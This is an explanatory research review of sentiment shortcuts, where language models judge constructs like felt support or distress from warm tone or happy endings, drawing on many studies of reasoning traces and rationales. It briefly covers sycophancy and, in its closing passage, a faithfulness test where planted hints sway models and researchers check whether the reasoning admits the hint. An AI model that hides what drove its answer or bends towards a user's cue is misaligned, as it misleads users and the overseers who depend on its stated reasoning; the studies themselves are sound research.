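# Sentiment shortcuts in language-model reasoning: when positive tone or a solved problem is mistaken for the concept being judged

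## What a sentiment shortcut is

A language model takes a sentiment shortcut when it answers a question about a text based on how positive or negative the text sounds, or on the fact that things turned out well, instead of the evidence the question requires. It might do this when asked whether a customer left satisfied or whether a teenager felt supported by her friends. The answer can still be correct, which makes the fault hard to spot.

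In an invented example, Dana, who is fifteen, loses the file for a history presentation the night before she has to give it. She tells her friends in a group chat, and they reply with hearts and "we've got you". One of them finds an older copy, and the presentation goes ahead. A researcher gives the chat to a model and asks whether Dana felt supported that evening. The model's answer is yes, but Dana answers no on a questionnaire. She was frightened of speaking in front of the class, and nobody had asked her about it even though she had hinted at it twice.

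Two cues in the chat suggest that Dana felt supported. The messages are warm, which gives the text positive sentiment, or a positive overall tone. The file also turned up, which is a resolution cue, a sign in the text that someone solved a problem or that a conflict ended. Either cue can easily appear without the other. If the friends had sent the same hearts but never found the file, the chat would still be warm. If one of them had written only "shared folder, check before you panic next time", that would have solved the problem in a cold tone. Dana might have felt supported in either case, since some people take great comfort in a curt friend who fixes things. The relevant evidence is what Dana wanted and whether anything she wrote suggests that she got it. Sometimes a chat contains no such evidence, and then the right answer is that we can't tell from the chat.

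### Constructs and proxies

A construct is the concept that a judgement is meant to measure, such as felt support or customer satisfaction. Nobody can observe a construct directly, so people use proxies, which are observable things that often accompany the construct but are not the same as it. Warm messages, for example, are a proxy for felt support. Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026) point out in *Seeing Is Not Knowing*, a study of adolescents' real messages, that such messages show that friends offered support but not whether the recipient felt it.

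How far a proxy falls short depends on what the concept requires. Pita (2026), in *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?*, gives an example from moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into types such as care. To label a text as care, a reader has to find a sentient being who suffers and an author who treats that suffering as morally relevant and takes a stance towards it. The reader also has to rule out neighbouring types such as fairness or loyalty. Words about harm don't establish any of this by themselves, and a clinical report of an injury is full of them. Pita argues that the words do indicate polarity, which is whether a text is positive or negative, and that a model judging polarity from the words alone is doing the job properly.

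Valence, which is closely related to sentiment, is how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion, event or word is. It is a coarse measure because it puts both compassion and outrage at the negative end of the scale, though a reader who confused them would misunderstand most of what the writer meant.

Many current models also write out steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. In Dana's case, a model might write that the friends were kind and found the file, so she felt supported. That trace would be a good clue to a sentiment shortcut, but not proof, because the written steps may not match the process that produced the answer.

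### Shortcut learning

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts in general as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under harder conditions. Their best-known example is an image classifier that recognises cows on grass but misses them on a beach, because cows in its training pictures reliably appeared on grass. They also describe rats that surprised researchers by seeming to distinguish colours in a maze despite poor colour vision, when in fact they were smelling the paint.

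Ordinary testing does not catch this, and Geirhos and colleagues showed why with a toy experiment. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. A network could solve the task by shape, by counting white pixels (the moons were smaller) or by position. All three rules give the right answer on new pictures with the same layout, so testing on those pictures cannot show which rule the network uses. When the researchers moved the objects, accuracy fell to chance, which showed that the network had learned position.

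A model can use tone as a shortcut. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) joined comments on a beer's aroma to comments on its palate, so that praise for the aroma always came with a high palate rating. They then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict the palate rating. It scored 91.2% on reviews where this pairing held and 69.5% on reviews where it didn't, because it had partly relied on positive words about the aroma to judge the palate. Larger models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families were not reliably more robust, though all of these models are now old.

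*Truth over Tricks* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a harsher test of misinformation detectors. The researchers had a language model rewrite items in a positive or negative tone, so that tone was paired with truthfulness in the training data and the pairing was reversed in the test data. BERT's average accuracy fell from 78.1% to 9.1%, so far below chance that it must have been following tone nearly everywhere. Llama 3, which the researchers prompted but did not train, fell only from 58.8% to 52.6%. This is weak evidence that large models resist the shortcut, because Llama 3 could not have learned the pairing from training data it never saw, and its accuracy was already too close to chance to fall very far.

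The concern with a prompted model is instead that it may rely on associations learned in general training, such as the association between kind words and grateful people. Newer models still take shortcuts in general. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, concludes that language models frequently rely on surface patterns instead of doing the reasoning a task requires. The survey covers reasoning in general and gives no rate for shortcuts based on tone.

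### When tone is fair evidence

Using a proxy is not always a mistake. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate features that are irrelevant to an answer from features that a good reader needs but cannot rely on alone. They use two quantities. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature changes the label, in a text that has both. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature makes the label appear, in a text that has neither. They define a feature's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency.

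A director's name in a film review scores low on both necessity and sufficiency, because replacing "Spielberg" with another name doesn't change the verdict on the film. The word "not" is often necessary for a contradiction, since removing it can turn the contradiction into something else, but it isn't sufficient, because plenty of sentences contain "not" without contradicting anything. A model should depend on "not", and Joshi and colleagues see a fault only when it ignores the other words that the answer needs.

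How much tone should count as evidence depends on the construct being judged. It is almost irrelevant to whether a news item is true. It is partial evidence of felt support, because people whose friends write warmly to them probably feel supported more often, and a model that ignored tone would judge felt support less accurately. Warmth is not strictly necessary for felt support, as the curt friend with the shared folder shows. The error in Dana's case is treating it as sufficient. So a change in a model's answer after a change in tone does not by itself establish a shortcut, since for some constructs the answer should change a little.

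### Two hundred conversations

A model can score well while relying on a shortcut. The numbers in the following example are invented, so they aren't evidence of how common this error is. Suppose a researcher has 200 conversations and, for each, the person's own report of whether they felt supported. That report is the reference label, the answer that counts as correct.

| | Felt supported | Did not feel supported |
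|---|---|---|
| Warm conversation | 80 | 20 |
| Cold conversation | 20 | 80 |

A model that relies only on tone answers "supported" for every warm conversation and "not supported" for every cold one. It gets 160 of 200 right, or 80%. It gets the other 40 wrong because they are mismatch cases, in which the tone or outcome suggests one answer and the construct calls for the other.

Suppose a second model weighs the relevant evidence imperfectly and is right 80% of the time in every cell of the table. It also scores 80% overall, but it gets 32 of the 40 mismatch cases right. Overall accuracy therefore can't distinguish the two models. The tone-only model's score also depends entirely on the share of mismatch cases in the collection. If that share is *m*, its accuracy is 1 − *m*, so it would score 95% on a collection with 5% mismatch cases and 50% on one with half.

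Correlations can mislead in the same way. In this example, both models' answers correlate with the self-reports at 0.6, but the tone-only model's answers correlate with tone at 1.0 and the other model's at 0.36. These two correlations check what measurement specialists call convergent and discriminant validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) explains that a test has convergent validity if it agrees with tests of similar things, and discriminant validity if it agrees only with those. Researchers who measure social concepts with language models mostly check convergent validity, according to *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026), and a tone-only model can pass that check.

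In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) found a pattern very like the one in the invented table. They studied models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. One crude rule for this task is that the second sentence follows if all its words appear in the first. In a standard training set, they counted 2,158 examples that supported the rule and only 261 that contradicted it. Four models trained on that set scored well on its usual test. On new sentences, the models were almost always correct when the rule gave the right answer, but their accuracy was mostly under 10% when it gave the wrong one. Guessing would have been 50% accurate.

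A low score on mismatch cases needs careful interpretation, because these cases may be harder for reasons other than the shortcut. Joshi and colleagues tested RoBERTa-large, a later model of the same general type, on two sets of sentences where the word-overlap rule gives the wrong answer. It scored 56.2% on the set built by McCoy's team and 93.6% on the set drawn from the standard data. Part of the failure on McCoy's set may therefore have come from unfamiliar grammar.

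The reference label also has to be chosen carefully. Pita describes an experiment in which ChatGPT and human raters judged romantic attraction from transcripts of speed dates. Their ratings correlated with each other at 0.21 to 0.35, but at only about 0.12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details. Both treated negation as a sign of rejection, although in these transcripts it weakly predicted attraction. If the researchers had used the human ratings as the reference label, they would have counted this shared mistake as correct.

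### Asking for "sentiment"

Some confusion comes from the word "sentiment" in the question, which researchers have used to mean emotion, opinion, the expected direction of a market, or a vague scale from good to bad. *What is Sentiment Meant to Mean to Language Models?* (Burnham, 2024) tested how GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3 8B respond to the word. It used 2,390 tweets about politicians, labelled by hand for stance (support, opposition or no opinion), and 2,000 tweets labelled for emotional valence. One prompt described stance and asked for it, another did the same for valence, and the last asked for sentiment without defining it.

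The sentiment labels agreed most with the valence labels and much less with the stance labels. On the tweets about politicians, all three models matched the human labels best with the stance prompt, second best with the sentiment prompt, and worst with the valence prompt. On the other set, the valence prompt did slightly but consistently better than the sentiment prompt. Burnham estimated that using a sentiment prompt to measure opinion would give the right label at most about two-thirds of the time, before counting other kinds of mistake.

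These results are dated, since newer models have replaced all three. The sentiment prompt was also the only one that didn't describe its concept, so some of the gain may have come from simply including a description. And a researcher who asks for sentiment when they want opinion has mostly made their own mistake. Dana's case is a stricter example of the failure, because the question names the construct and the answer still follows the tone.

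### Sycophancy and misread tone

Readers who know the literature on chatbots may take sentiment shortcuts for sycophancy. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026), following earlier work, defines sycophancy as a model aligning its response with a user's stated or inferred beliefs even when they are wrong. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose a stricter test. A response is sycophantic only if the user gives a cue, such as a belief or a self-image, the response shifts towards that cue, and the shift reduces accuracy, scrutiny or independence.

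A sentiment shortcut can occur without any cue from the user. The researcher who asked about Dana put the question neutrally and expressed no view that could have swayed the answer. Suppose instead that Dana's mother pastes in the chat and adds, "Her friends were wonderful to her, weren't they?" A yes could now come from the warm messages or from the mother's remark. To find out which, one can vary the remark while keeping the chat fixed, then vary the tone of the chat while keeping the question neutral. The two influences are harder to separate when the user also wrote the text, as when someone shares a cheerful account of their own week and asks what it shows, because the same words supply both the tone and the cue.

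A model can also misread the tone. In *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016) found that sentiment is hard even for people to label. Someone who mocks an opponent may be enjoying it while holding a negative attitude, and a prayer for few casualties uses kind words about a terrible event. The researchers therefore asked annotators what kind of language the speaker was using, so that they wouldn't base their labels on whether the event was good or bad, and included a separate option for sarcasm and ridicule.

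If Dana had written "wow, thanks for all the help" sarcastically, a model that took it for gratitude would have misread the tone, whatever other errors it made. Asking the model about tone separately helps distinguish this error from a sentiment shortcut. If the model calls the sarcastic line sincere, the error starts with misreading the tone. If it describes the tone correctly but still gives the wrong answer about whether Dana felt supported, a sentiment shortcut is a possible cause.

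## What models write when they mistake friendly messages for felt support

Reasoning traces are an obvious place to look for sentiment shortcuts, because a model that relies on a warm tone or a happy ending will sometimes write that down. The written reason may not be what produced the answer, but it does show what the model gave as a justification. Some recent studies have read traces closely, and in one, a model treated a happy ending as a reason to disregard weeks of worry.

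### When the story ends well

In *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026) asked people and language models whether the writer of each Reddit post had disclosed no distress, mild distress, or moderate or greater distress. The 1,198 posts came from six forums, for men, women, non-binary people, veterans, mothers and fathers. Each post's reference label combined the ratings of about four people who shared the forum's identity and knew where the post came from.

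One forum post, by someone who had just come out as non-binary, describes poor sleep and weeks of worry about how it would go, and ends with relief that it went well. The forum's raters called the distress mild. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model (one anyone can download and run), wrote that the distress was "temporary and resolved" and rated it "none". It gave the same answer when the researchers told it which forum the post came from and showed it how members had labelled other posts.

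The relief at the end is a resolution cue, and the model treated it as cancelling the worry. The rating instructions reserve "none" for posts that express no negative feeling of the author's own, or whose distress is fleeting, trivial, hypothetical or someone else's. They list visible coping or optimism under "mild", so a worried post with a cheerful ending fits "mild" almost exactly. Qwen3's stated reason for its answer was that the author had no current negative state, but the instructions don't require the negative state to be current.

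Qwen3's reading of the coming-out post is defensible if the question is about how the author feels now. The model gave the good outcome as its decisive reason, and a good outcome is fair evidence of someone's present state. The instructions don't say whether to rate that state or the whole episode. People disagreed on this too. When one veteran described a suicide attempt followed by steady medication and a return to work, fellow veterans saw no distress in the post, while outsiders rated the distress moderate or above.

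Aquilina and colleagues call this pattern "temporal and resolution discounting", and they found that models could also make the reverse mistake, treating worry from a post's backstory as current. In another trace, Olmo-3-7B-Think considered a veteran's annoyance at missing an official phone call. The model noted that the veteran had called back, seemed to treat the matter as settled, and chose "none" with low confidence. It was reasonable to consider the return call here, because the post contained little more than an "ugh" and a tip for other veterans.

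### Strong words and jokes

Most of the open-weight models' mistakes in this study overstated distress instead. The models often relied on a single strong phrase. A man with a good income and no family asked how others in his position felt, and added that he had "lost all hope". Both models whose traces the researchers read rated the post moderate or above, with or without information about the forum. The researchers took the phrase to be colloquial and saw nothing in the post about trouble coping with daily life. But the instructions list explicit hopelessness as enough for the top rating, so the models were also following a rule literally.

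Models also inferred that distress was disrupting someone's life when the post didn't say so. Qwen3 gave the top rating to a post about an "existential crisis" over a relationship, which the forum's raters had called mild. After seeing examples from the forum, it changed its answer to mild, writing that the author was looking for solutions and showed no clear trouble functioning.

The examples could also make a model overcorrect. In one post, a veteran felt guilty about an expected disability rating and mentioned "icky thoughts" of self-harm. The forum's raters called the post mild. Qwen3 first rated it moderate or above, then switched to none after seeing the examples, because the post resembled a routine question about benefits.

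The researchers analysed 148 traces, from two models that each read 37 posts under two sets of instructions. They chose the posts to represent particular outcomes, such as overestimates that the examples corrected or turned into underestimates, so the traces can't show how often a happy ending misleads a model. The ratings for the full collection give a rough idea of the direction of the errors. Olmo-3 models rated distress too high on 42% of posts and too low on 4%, while Qwen3 models rated it too high on 23% and too low on 15%. Lowering a distress rating because a post ends happily can't explain overestimates, which were most of these models' errors. It could matter more for Claude Opus 4, which rated 33.7% of posts too low and 9.6% too high, but the researchers analysed no traces from that model. All of these models date from 2025, and newer ones have replaced them.

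Tone can mislead people too. A pregnant woman joked that her baby was wedged in so tightly that she expected a scene from the film *Alien*. Other mothers rated her distress moderate or above, while outsiders saw none. One of the veterans who rated posts told the researchers that veterans tend to hide their feelings and that a reader has to look between the lines. The researchers picked these posts because the two groups disagreed, so the posts don't show how often jokes fool readers. But the choice of human raters matters, because if outsiders' ratings had been the reference label, a model fooled by the joke would have counted as correct.

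### Eighty teenagers' messages

Ding and colleagues studied a situation much closer to Dana's. Eighty adolescents aged 12 to 18 with a history of depression or suicidal thoughts and behaviour donated their private Instagram messages and filled in eight questionnaires about the past month, on subjects such as support, belonging, discrimination and sleep. The researchers then had ten open-weight reasoning models, with 8 billion to 120 billion parameters, predict each participant's answers from messages sent in the same 30 days.

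A month of messages can be too much to give a model at once, so in the version that worked best, the researchers gave each model a selection. A model first wrote phrases that people might use in chat to describe the relevant experience. For sleep trouble, one template described someone who had gone to bed but was still awake at a certain time. A search tool used these phrases to find up to 24 short excerpts per questionnaire. The model read the excerpts and estimated the participant's average score on that questionnaire.

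The researchers ranked these estimates by how far they fell from the participant's own score. They then picked 204 traces, half with lower error and half with higher error, covering all ten models and all eight questionnaires.

Nobody on the team read the teenagers' messages. This precaution also protected the friends who had written many of them. Before anyone analysed a trace, a locally run model replaced each message quoted or paraphrased in it with a short description, such as "emotional support offered". The researchers merged these descriptions into 33 types of evidence.

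They also split each trace into sentences and labelled what each sentence did. In a trace about sleep, a sentence reporting that some messages came after midnight counts as finding evidence, and one concluding that late-night messaging was common counts as interpretation. A sentence concluding that the participant was distressed about sleep is also interpretation, but it gets an additional label because it infers a feeling that the messages don't establish. Deciding whether the messages count towards a particular question is judgement, and turning that judgement into a number is scoring. Other labels covered steps such as restating the task, expressing doubt and checking earlier steps. Models often moved back and forth between these steps, and some assigned a tentative score before they had finished weighing the evidence.

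Two people independently labelled 40 of the traces, which contain 6,658 sentences. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.865 on the main labels and 0.753 on the additional ones, which is good for such fine distinctions. For the other 164 traces, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested labels and a person checked every one. The suggested and final labels agreed at 0.91, but this is weaker evidence of reliability because a person who starts from a suggested label may be inclined to keep it.

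### Support at 3.8, belonging at 7

In one trace, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B found friends who replied supportively, listened and offered practical help. It classed all of this as direct evidence of support and reasoned that such evidence called for a high score. It predicted 3.8 on the support questionnaire, which runs from 0 to 4, but the participant's own score was 0.

On the belonging questionnaire, which runs from 1 to 7, gpt-oss-20b predicted a 7 for a participant who scored 2. It cited affectionate emojis, two-sided conversations, and shared activities. Some of the affection came from the participant, so the model partly inferred how the teenager felt from how warmly they wrote to other people. A lonely teenager may well write warmly, perhaps in the hope of being included.

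A model can also be too strict. In another trace, a model found several supportive exchanges but rejected many of them because the participant was giving the support, the friend was asking for it, or the chat seemed casual. Checking who supported whom was sensible, since the questionnaire calls for it, but the model predicted 0 for support when the participant's score was 3.2. Telling models to discount friendly messages would probably produce more errors of this kind.

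These traces are extreme cases. On average, predictions in this version missed by about 1.2 points on the support scale and 1.4 points on the belonging scale.

Offers of emotional support made up 32.1% of the evidence that models cited for the support questionnaire, and expressions of affection made up 45.7% of the evidence for belonging. The table compares these shares with those for other questionnaires and shows how well the predicted scores correlated with the participants' own.

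| Questionnaire | Evidence cited most often | Correlation with self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about mental health | Suicidal thoughts (28.6%) | 0.38 |
| Discrimination | Four kinds of slurs, insults and remarks about identity or appearance (85.3% together) | 0.31 |
| Bad experiences with peers | Social exclusion (22.5%) | 0.27 |
| Sleep disturbance | Trouble sleeping (53.3%) | 0.05 |
| Belonging | Affection (45.7%) | 0.05 |
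| Comparing oneself with others | Everyday chat (32.9%) | −0.14 |
| Support | Emotional support offered (32.1%) | −0.22 |

The remaining questionnaire, on problematic internet use, had a correlation of −0.23. The correlation for support may not be truly negative, because with 79 participants, a real correlation of zero would produce a value this far from zero about one time in twenty. It is safer to conclude that the models could not tell which teenagers would report more support.

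Searching with the chat-like phrases instead of the questionnaire's own wording improved predictions for most other questionnaires but made them worse for support. The correlation went from −0.16 to −0.22, and the predicted scores were further from the participants' answers. Ding and colleagues suggest that a teenager who receives many supportive messages may need more help. If so, a model that raises its estimate each time it finds another such message will become less accurate.

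The average error in predicted belonging scores looks better, at 24% of the length of the scale, but only 30.6% of predictions fell in the same quarter of the scale as the participant's score. The predictions also varied only half as much as the real scores. A model can get fairly close to most people's scores by guessing near the middle, but those guesses do little to identify who feels left out.

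### Insults and blocking

The models did better when the questionnaire asked about something that happened in the messages. In one lower-error trace about peers, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B matched an exchange about blocking to the question on blocking, and a public post to the question on embarrassing posts. It excluded an insult because it was aimed at someone else. Magistral-Small-2509 made a similar distinction when judging discrimination, counting remarks about the participant's race and weight but not a remark about another person's sexuality.

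When models made errors on these questionnaires, they often misidentified the person a message was about. One model combined several mentions of suicidal thoughts with the participant's replies to friends' disclosures and gave a score of 3.5 out of 4 for talking about mental health, though the participant had scored 0. Even the highest correlations for these questionnaires were modest.

Ding and colleagues explain the contrast by noting that a message can contain an insult but can convey the feeling of being supported only if someone writes about it. This is a good explanation for belonging, whose four questions ask whether participants felt that they belonged, felt fortunate to have caring friends, felt connected, and felt close to others. The participant who scored 2 had given low answers to those questions while exchanging affectionate messages, the same sort of mismatch as in Dana's case.

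It works less well for support. The support questionnaire mostly asks how often a friend or follower posted or messaged to help, to listen, or to show that the participant could count on them. A message archive ought to show many of these events. The discrimination questionnaire instead asks whether participants "felt discriminated against". Going by the wording alone, support should have been easier to see in the archive than discrimination.

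So the participant who scored 0 for support reported that supportive messages had never come, not that the messages had failed to comfort them. The participant may have forgotten the messages or not seen them as real attempts to help, or the model may have misread who was helping whom. Nobody read the messages, so nobody can tell which. The case still shows a model going straight from supportive messages to a high score, but it is weaker evidence about felt support than the gap between 3.8 and 0 first suggests.

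The two kinds of message may also differ in how common they are. Slurs are fairly specific, whereas kind words turn up in most friendships. If nearly every teenager's excerpts contain some affection, its presence won't help a model tell the teenagers apart.

### Warm tone or real help

The descriptions of evidence record what a message did, such as offering support or expressing affection, not how warm it sounded. An offer of help is usually both supportive and friendly, so the model that predicted 3.8 may have responded to the friendly tone, the practical help, or both. To tell which, researchers would need messages that help without warmth, like the curt note about the shared folder, and messages that are warm but offer no help. The belonging trace comes closer to a sentiment shortcut because emojis and affectionate language convey mostly tone, but shared activities also appear in the trace.

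Ding and colleagues chose half of their traces for high error, so the traces can't show how common any of these mistakes is. The 204 traces cover about 3% of the more than 6,000 possible predictions from ten models and eight questionnaires. The shares in the table describe the evidence cited in these traces and may not hold for the other predictions.

Leaps from messages to feelings made up 0.76% of all sentence labels in the higher-error traces and 0.69% in the lower-error ones, a smaller difference than one might expect. This must be partly because the researchers had asked the models to predict what participants would say about themselves, which is hard to do without guessing at feelings. Finding such a leap in a trace is therefore not enough to show that the answer is wrong.

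Other differences were larger. Checking earlier steps accounted for 26.4% of labels in lower-error traces and 21.0% in higher-error ones. Higher-error traces contained more sentences that only located or listed evidence (17.4% against 12.6%) and somewhat fewer that interpreted it. This fits the idea that models make errors by gathering friendly messages without interpreting them. But the researchers didn't test whether these differences could be due to chance, and extra checking doesn't necessarily make an answer better.

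The study also provides little information about how often models identify evidence as insufficient. The instructions let a model return no score in such cases, but the researchers treated those responses as invalid runs. They made five attempts for each prediction and took the median of the valid ones. Declining to give a score could be the best response to a question like the one about Dana, but this method would have excluded it from the results.

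Some traces did end in a score even though evidence was missing. One model looked for signs that social media made a participant anxious or kept them from other activities, found none, and gave the lowest possible score, but the participant's actual score was 3.33 out of 4. The model took the lack of evidence to mean that the participant didn't have these problems, much as other models took friendly messages to mean that a participant felt supported. Ding and colleagues propose making models check that they have enough evidence before predicting, but haven't tested this.

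### Damage control in the courtroom

Models can mistake how something is said for the effect it has, even when nobody is being friendly. In *Strategic Dialogue Assessment*, Zheng, Li and Beaver (2026) asked whether witnesses' answers under cross-examination helped or hurt their own side. They collected 3,325 question-and-answer pairs from three American criminal trials, including O. J. Simpson's, and had people annotate some of them.

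In one exchange, a prosecutor asks an expert on police coercion how many states and courts have refused to accept him as an expert. He replies that no state has. When pressed about courts, he admits that one case rejected a line of testimony that would have relied on his, and begins to explain why. The explanation may soften the admission but doesn't undo it, so a reader has to judge what he conceded separately from how well he handled it.

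The models that Zheng and colleagues tested often failed to distinguish these. Larger models tended to match the human judgements more closely. Models with enhanced reasoning often did worse, especially at recognising answers that hurt the witness's side. They tended to mistake superficial damage control for the overall effect of what the witness had said, and struggled with witnesses who contradicted themselves.

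GPT-4o also counted the manner of an answer against a witness. A flight attendant, asked whether she had falsified an incident report, replied that a colleague had once "corrected" one. GPT-4o judged that this hurt her side because it was evasive. Zheng and colleagues argue that it helped her because it tended to clear her of the charge.

This is only analogous to a sentiment shortcut, because a smooth answer isn't necessarily a positive one and the study didn't vary or measure tone. Its results are still a reason for caution about reasoning traces, because they suggest that longer reasoning doesn't reliably stop a model from judging by surface features. Ding and colleagues couldn't test this with their teenagers, since all ten of their models were reasoning models.

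### Breaking the construct into questions

A trace contains whatever reasons a model writes, and it may leave out the one that matters. Pita proposes a stricter method: the researcher decides in advance what the model must show. The proposal is theoretical, with no new experiments and no examples of a model treating positive tone or a solved problem as proof of a construct, but the argument helps explain what went wrong with the friendly messages.

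Pita illustrates this mistake with a story about a boy and a robot who find an inscription in a cave about three people, a stone that closed behind them, and their last breath. The robot concludes from the words about death that the inscription is a warning. The boy has learned that a warning is meant to turn the reader back, while a consecration is meant to keep the dead present and have the reader carry on their path. This inscription keeps the dead present and never turns the reader back, so he decides that it is a consecration. The robot understood all the words but didn't consider how the text placed the reader in relation to the dead. Similarly, the model that predicted 7 for belonging identified plenty of affection but didn't establish how the participant felt about it.

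Asking a model to work in steps doesn't guarantee that the steps test the right thing. Pita discusses a study by Hou and colleagues in which a model coded students' comments on a text. One step was meant to detect whether a student had made an original argument, but the prompt told the model to look for words such as "think" and "believe". Giving the model the text the students were discussing made it less accurate. Pita sees this as a sign that the model was relying on vocabulary, since having the text should have helped if the model was comparing the comments with it. That is plausible, but extra text can also make a model less accurate by distracting it.

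Shortcuts like these can add systematic bias as well as random error. Pita also describes work by Ashwin and colleagues, who had four models code 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts. For low educational ambition, the errors were 48% more negative for refugees than for hosts, enough to create a difference between the groups that wasn't in the interviews. The study didn't identify which features of the text caused the errors. A shortcut based on warmth could have the same effect wherever one group writes more affectionately than another, because the model would report a difference in support when the groups differed only in style.

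Pita's proposed remedy, grain calibration, breaks a construct into yes-or-no questions and has the model quote the words that justify each answer. A stated formula then combines the answers, so anyone can inspect the weight given to each question. For belonging, one question might be whether friends wrote warmly to the participant, and another whether the participant wrote anything about feeling close to them or left out. If nearly all the weight fell on the first question, the researcher would know that the measure mostly tracked the friends' warmth, even if its scores were often right.

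The researcher sets the weights by fitting the formula to labels from human coders. If the coders also mistook warmth for belonging, the formula would learn to do the same. Pita's safeguard is to compare the weights with what the theory of the construct requires and revise the questions when the two disagree. Pita leaves a full demonstration to a later paper, so nobody yet knows how well this works in practice. Whatever the weights, if a teenager never wrote about feeling close to anyone or left out, the model would have no words to quote for that question, and the researcher would see the gap before accepting a score of 7.

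## How shortcuts are counted in rationales, and whether rationales can be trusted

Ding and colleagues' selected traces show that models sometimes mistake friendly messages for felt support, but not how often. To get a rate, researchers need a fixed rule for recognising the shortcut and must apply it to every answer of a given kind.

In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) counted a different shortcut in models' rationales, which are written justifications for their answers. They asked models whether an image persuasively conveyed a message such as "Make coffee at home", and why. One model answered yes for a picture of a kitchen because it contained a coffee machine, although people had rated the picture unpersuasive. Lee and colleagues call this the message-relevance shortcut, in which a model treats content related to the message as proof that the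 image persuades. A coffee machine has no positive or negative tone, so this isn't a sentiment shortcut, but the same counting method would work for tone.

### Two rates

GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, was given the image, message and rationale for each "yes" answer and coded whether the rationale showed the shortcut. A rationale counted only if the presence of the coffee machine was its main justification and it did not explain how the picture would affect a viewer. The coding instructions contrast the kitchen with a picture of a frightened family indoors, with a flooded street outside, for a message about storing food before a typhoon. The rationale for that picture does not count as a shortcut because it explains that the family's fear would make viewers think about their own supplies. The coder ignores whether the "yes" was correct.

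Lee and colleagues then calculated two rates, where a false "yes" is a "yes" for an image that people had rated unpersuasive:

SC-Yes = ("yes" answers whose rationale shows the shortcut) ÷ (all "yes" answers)

SC-FP = (false "yes" answers whose rationale shows the shortcut) ÷ (all false "yes" answers)

In an invented example, a model judges 200 images and says yes to 120, 80 correctly and 40 wrongly. The coder finds the shortcut in 14 of the correct yes answers and 16 of the wrong ones. SC-Yes is 30 ÷ 120, or 25%, and SC-FP is 16 ÷ 40, or 40%.

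That 40% is the share of wrong "yes" answers that came with a shortcut rationale (16 of 40). "Yes" answers with a shortcut rationale were wrong 53% of the time (16 of 30), compared with 27% (24 of 90) for the other "yes" answers. Neither rate covers the 80 images to which the model said no. That omission would matter a great deal for sentiment shortcuts, since a cold tone can lead a model to answer "no", as it might with Dana's curt friend. A study of felt support would need matching rates for "no" answers.

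### Four models before and after training

Lee and colleagues tested four small open-weight models, all now well behind the best available. They measured each model before and after training it to write better rationales.

| Model | Shortcut in all "yes" answers, before → after | Shortcut in false "yes" answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 64.57% → 25.74% | 74.44% → 30.08% |
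| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20.47% → 12.64% | 20.30% → 15.76% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 13.85% → 11.35% | 16.29% → 12.81% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.83% → 4.43% | 0.70% → 9.95% |

Shortcut rates ranged from under 2% to about 65% across the untrained models, so a single rate for "language models" would be misleading. Phi gave shortcut rationales more often when its "yes" was wrong, but Qwen gave them equally often whether it was right or wrong.

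Gemma's rate was low, but it judged the images only slightly better than guessing would. Its balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on persuasive and unpersuasive images, was 55.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. Only about half of its rationales fitted what was in the picture. The coder looked for an explanation of how the image would affect people, so Gemma must usually have written one, but the coder did not check whether the explanation was any good.

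A larger model from the same family was given the right answers for about 823 images and wrote rationales for them. Some prompts asked it to weigh evidence against the image, and others asked only for evidence that supported the answer. Some focused on the whole scene and others on details. The small models learned to write rationales like these before answering. Their balanced accuracy rose from 52–62% to 73–76%. But models that Lee and colleagues trained on the right answers alone reached 72–75%, so it is hard to credit much of the gain to better reasoning.

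Gemma got worse on both rates, though by less than the percentages suggest. Each test set had about 206 images, half of them persuasive. Based on its precision and recall, Gemma gave roughly 72 false "yes" answers per test set before training and 23 afterwards. The rise from 0.70% to 9.95% therefore means an increase from about half a shortcut rationale per test set to about two. By the same calculation, Phi went from about 49 shortcut rationales per test set to 7, a much bigger improvement than the fall from 74% to 30% suggests.

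The automated coder agreed with human coders on 90% of rationales. This is raw agreement, so its meaning depends on how common the shortcut was among the rationales they compared. If both coders found it in 20% of cases, 90% agreement would give a Cohen's kappa of 0.69, which is fairly good. If both found it in only 5%, kappa would be about zero, because two coders who flagged 5% at random would agree just as often. Lee and colleagues had a similar problem when they used GPT-5 to judge whether rationales fitted the images. Its kappa against human judgements was 0.145. Rewriting the guidelines, adding examples and switching to GPT-6 Astra raised it to 0.418.

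### Planted hints

Even perfect coding of rationales shows only what a model wrote. It doesn't show whether the rationale reflects what produced the answer, which researchers call faithfulness. One way to test faithfulness is to plant a cue that changes the model's answer and check whether the model mentions the cue.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open-weight reasoning models, first without a hint and then with hints pointing to a wrong answer. The hints included claims that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and that it came from unauthorised access to the answer key. When a model switched to the hinted answer, a coder checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint.

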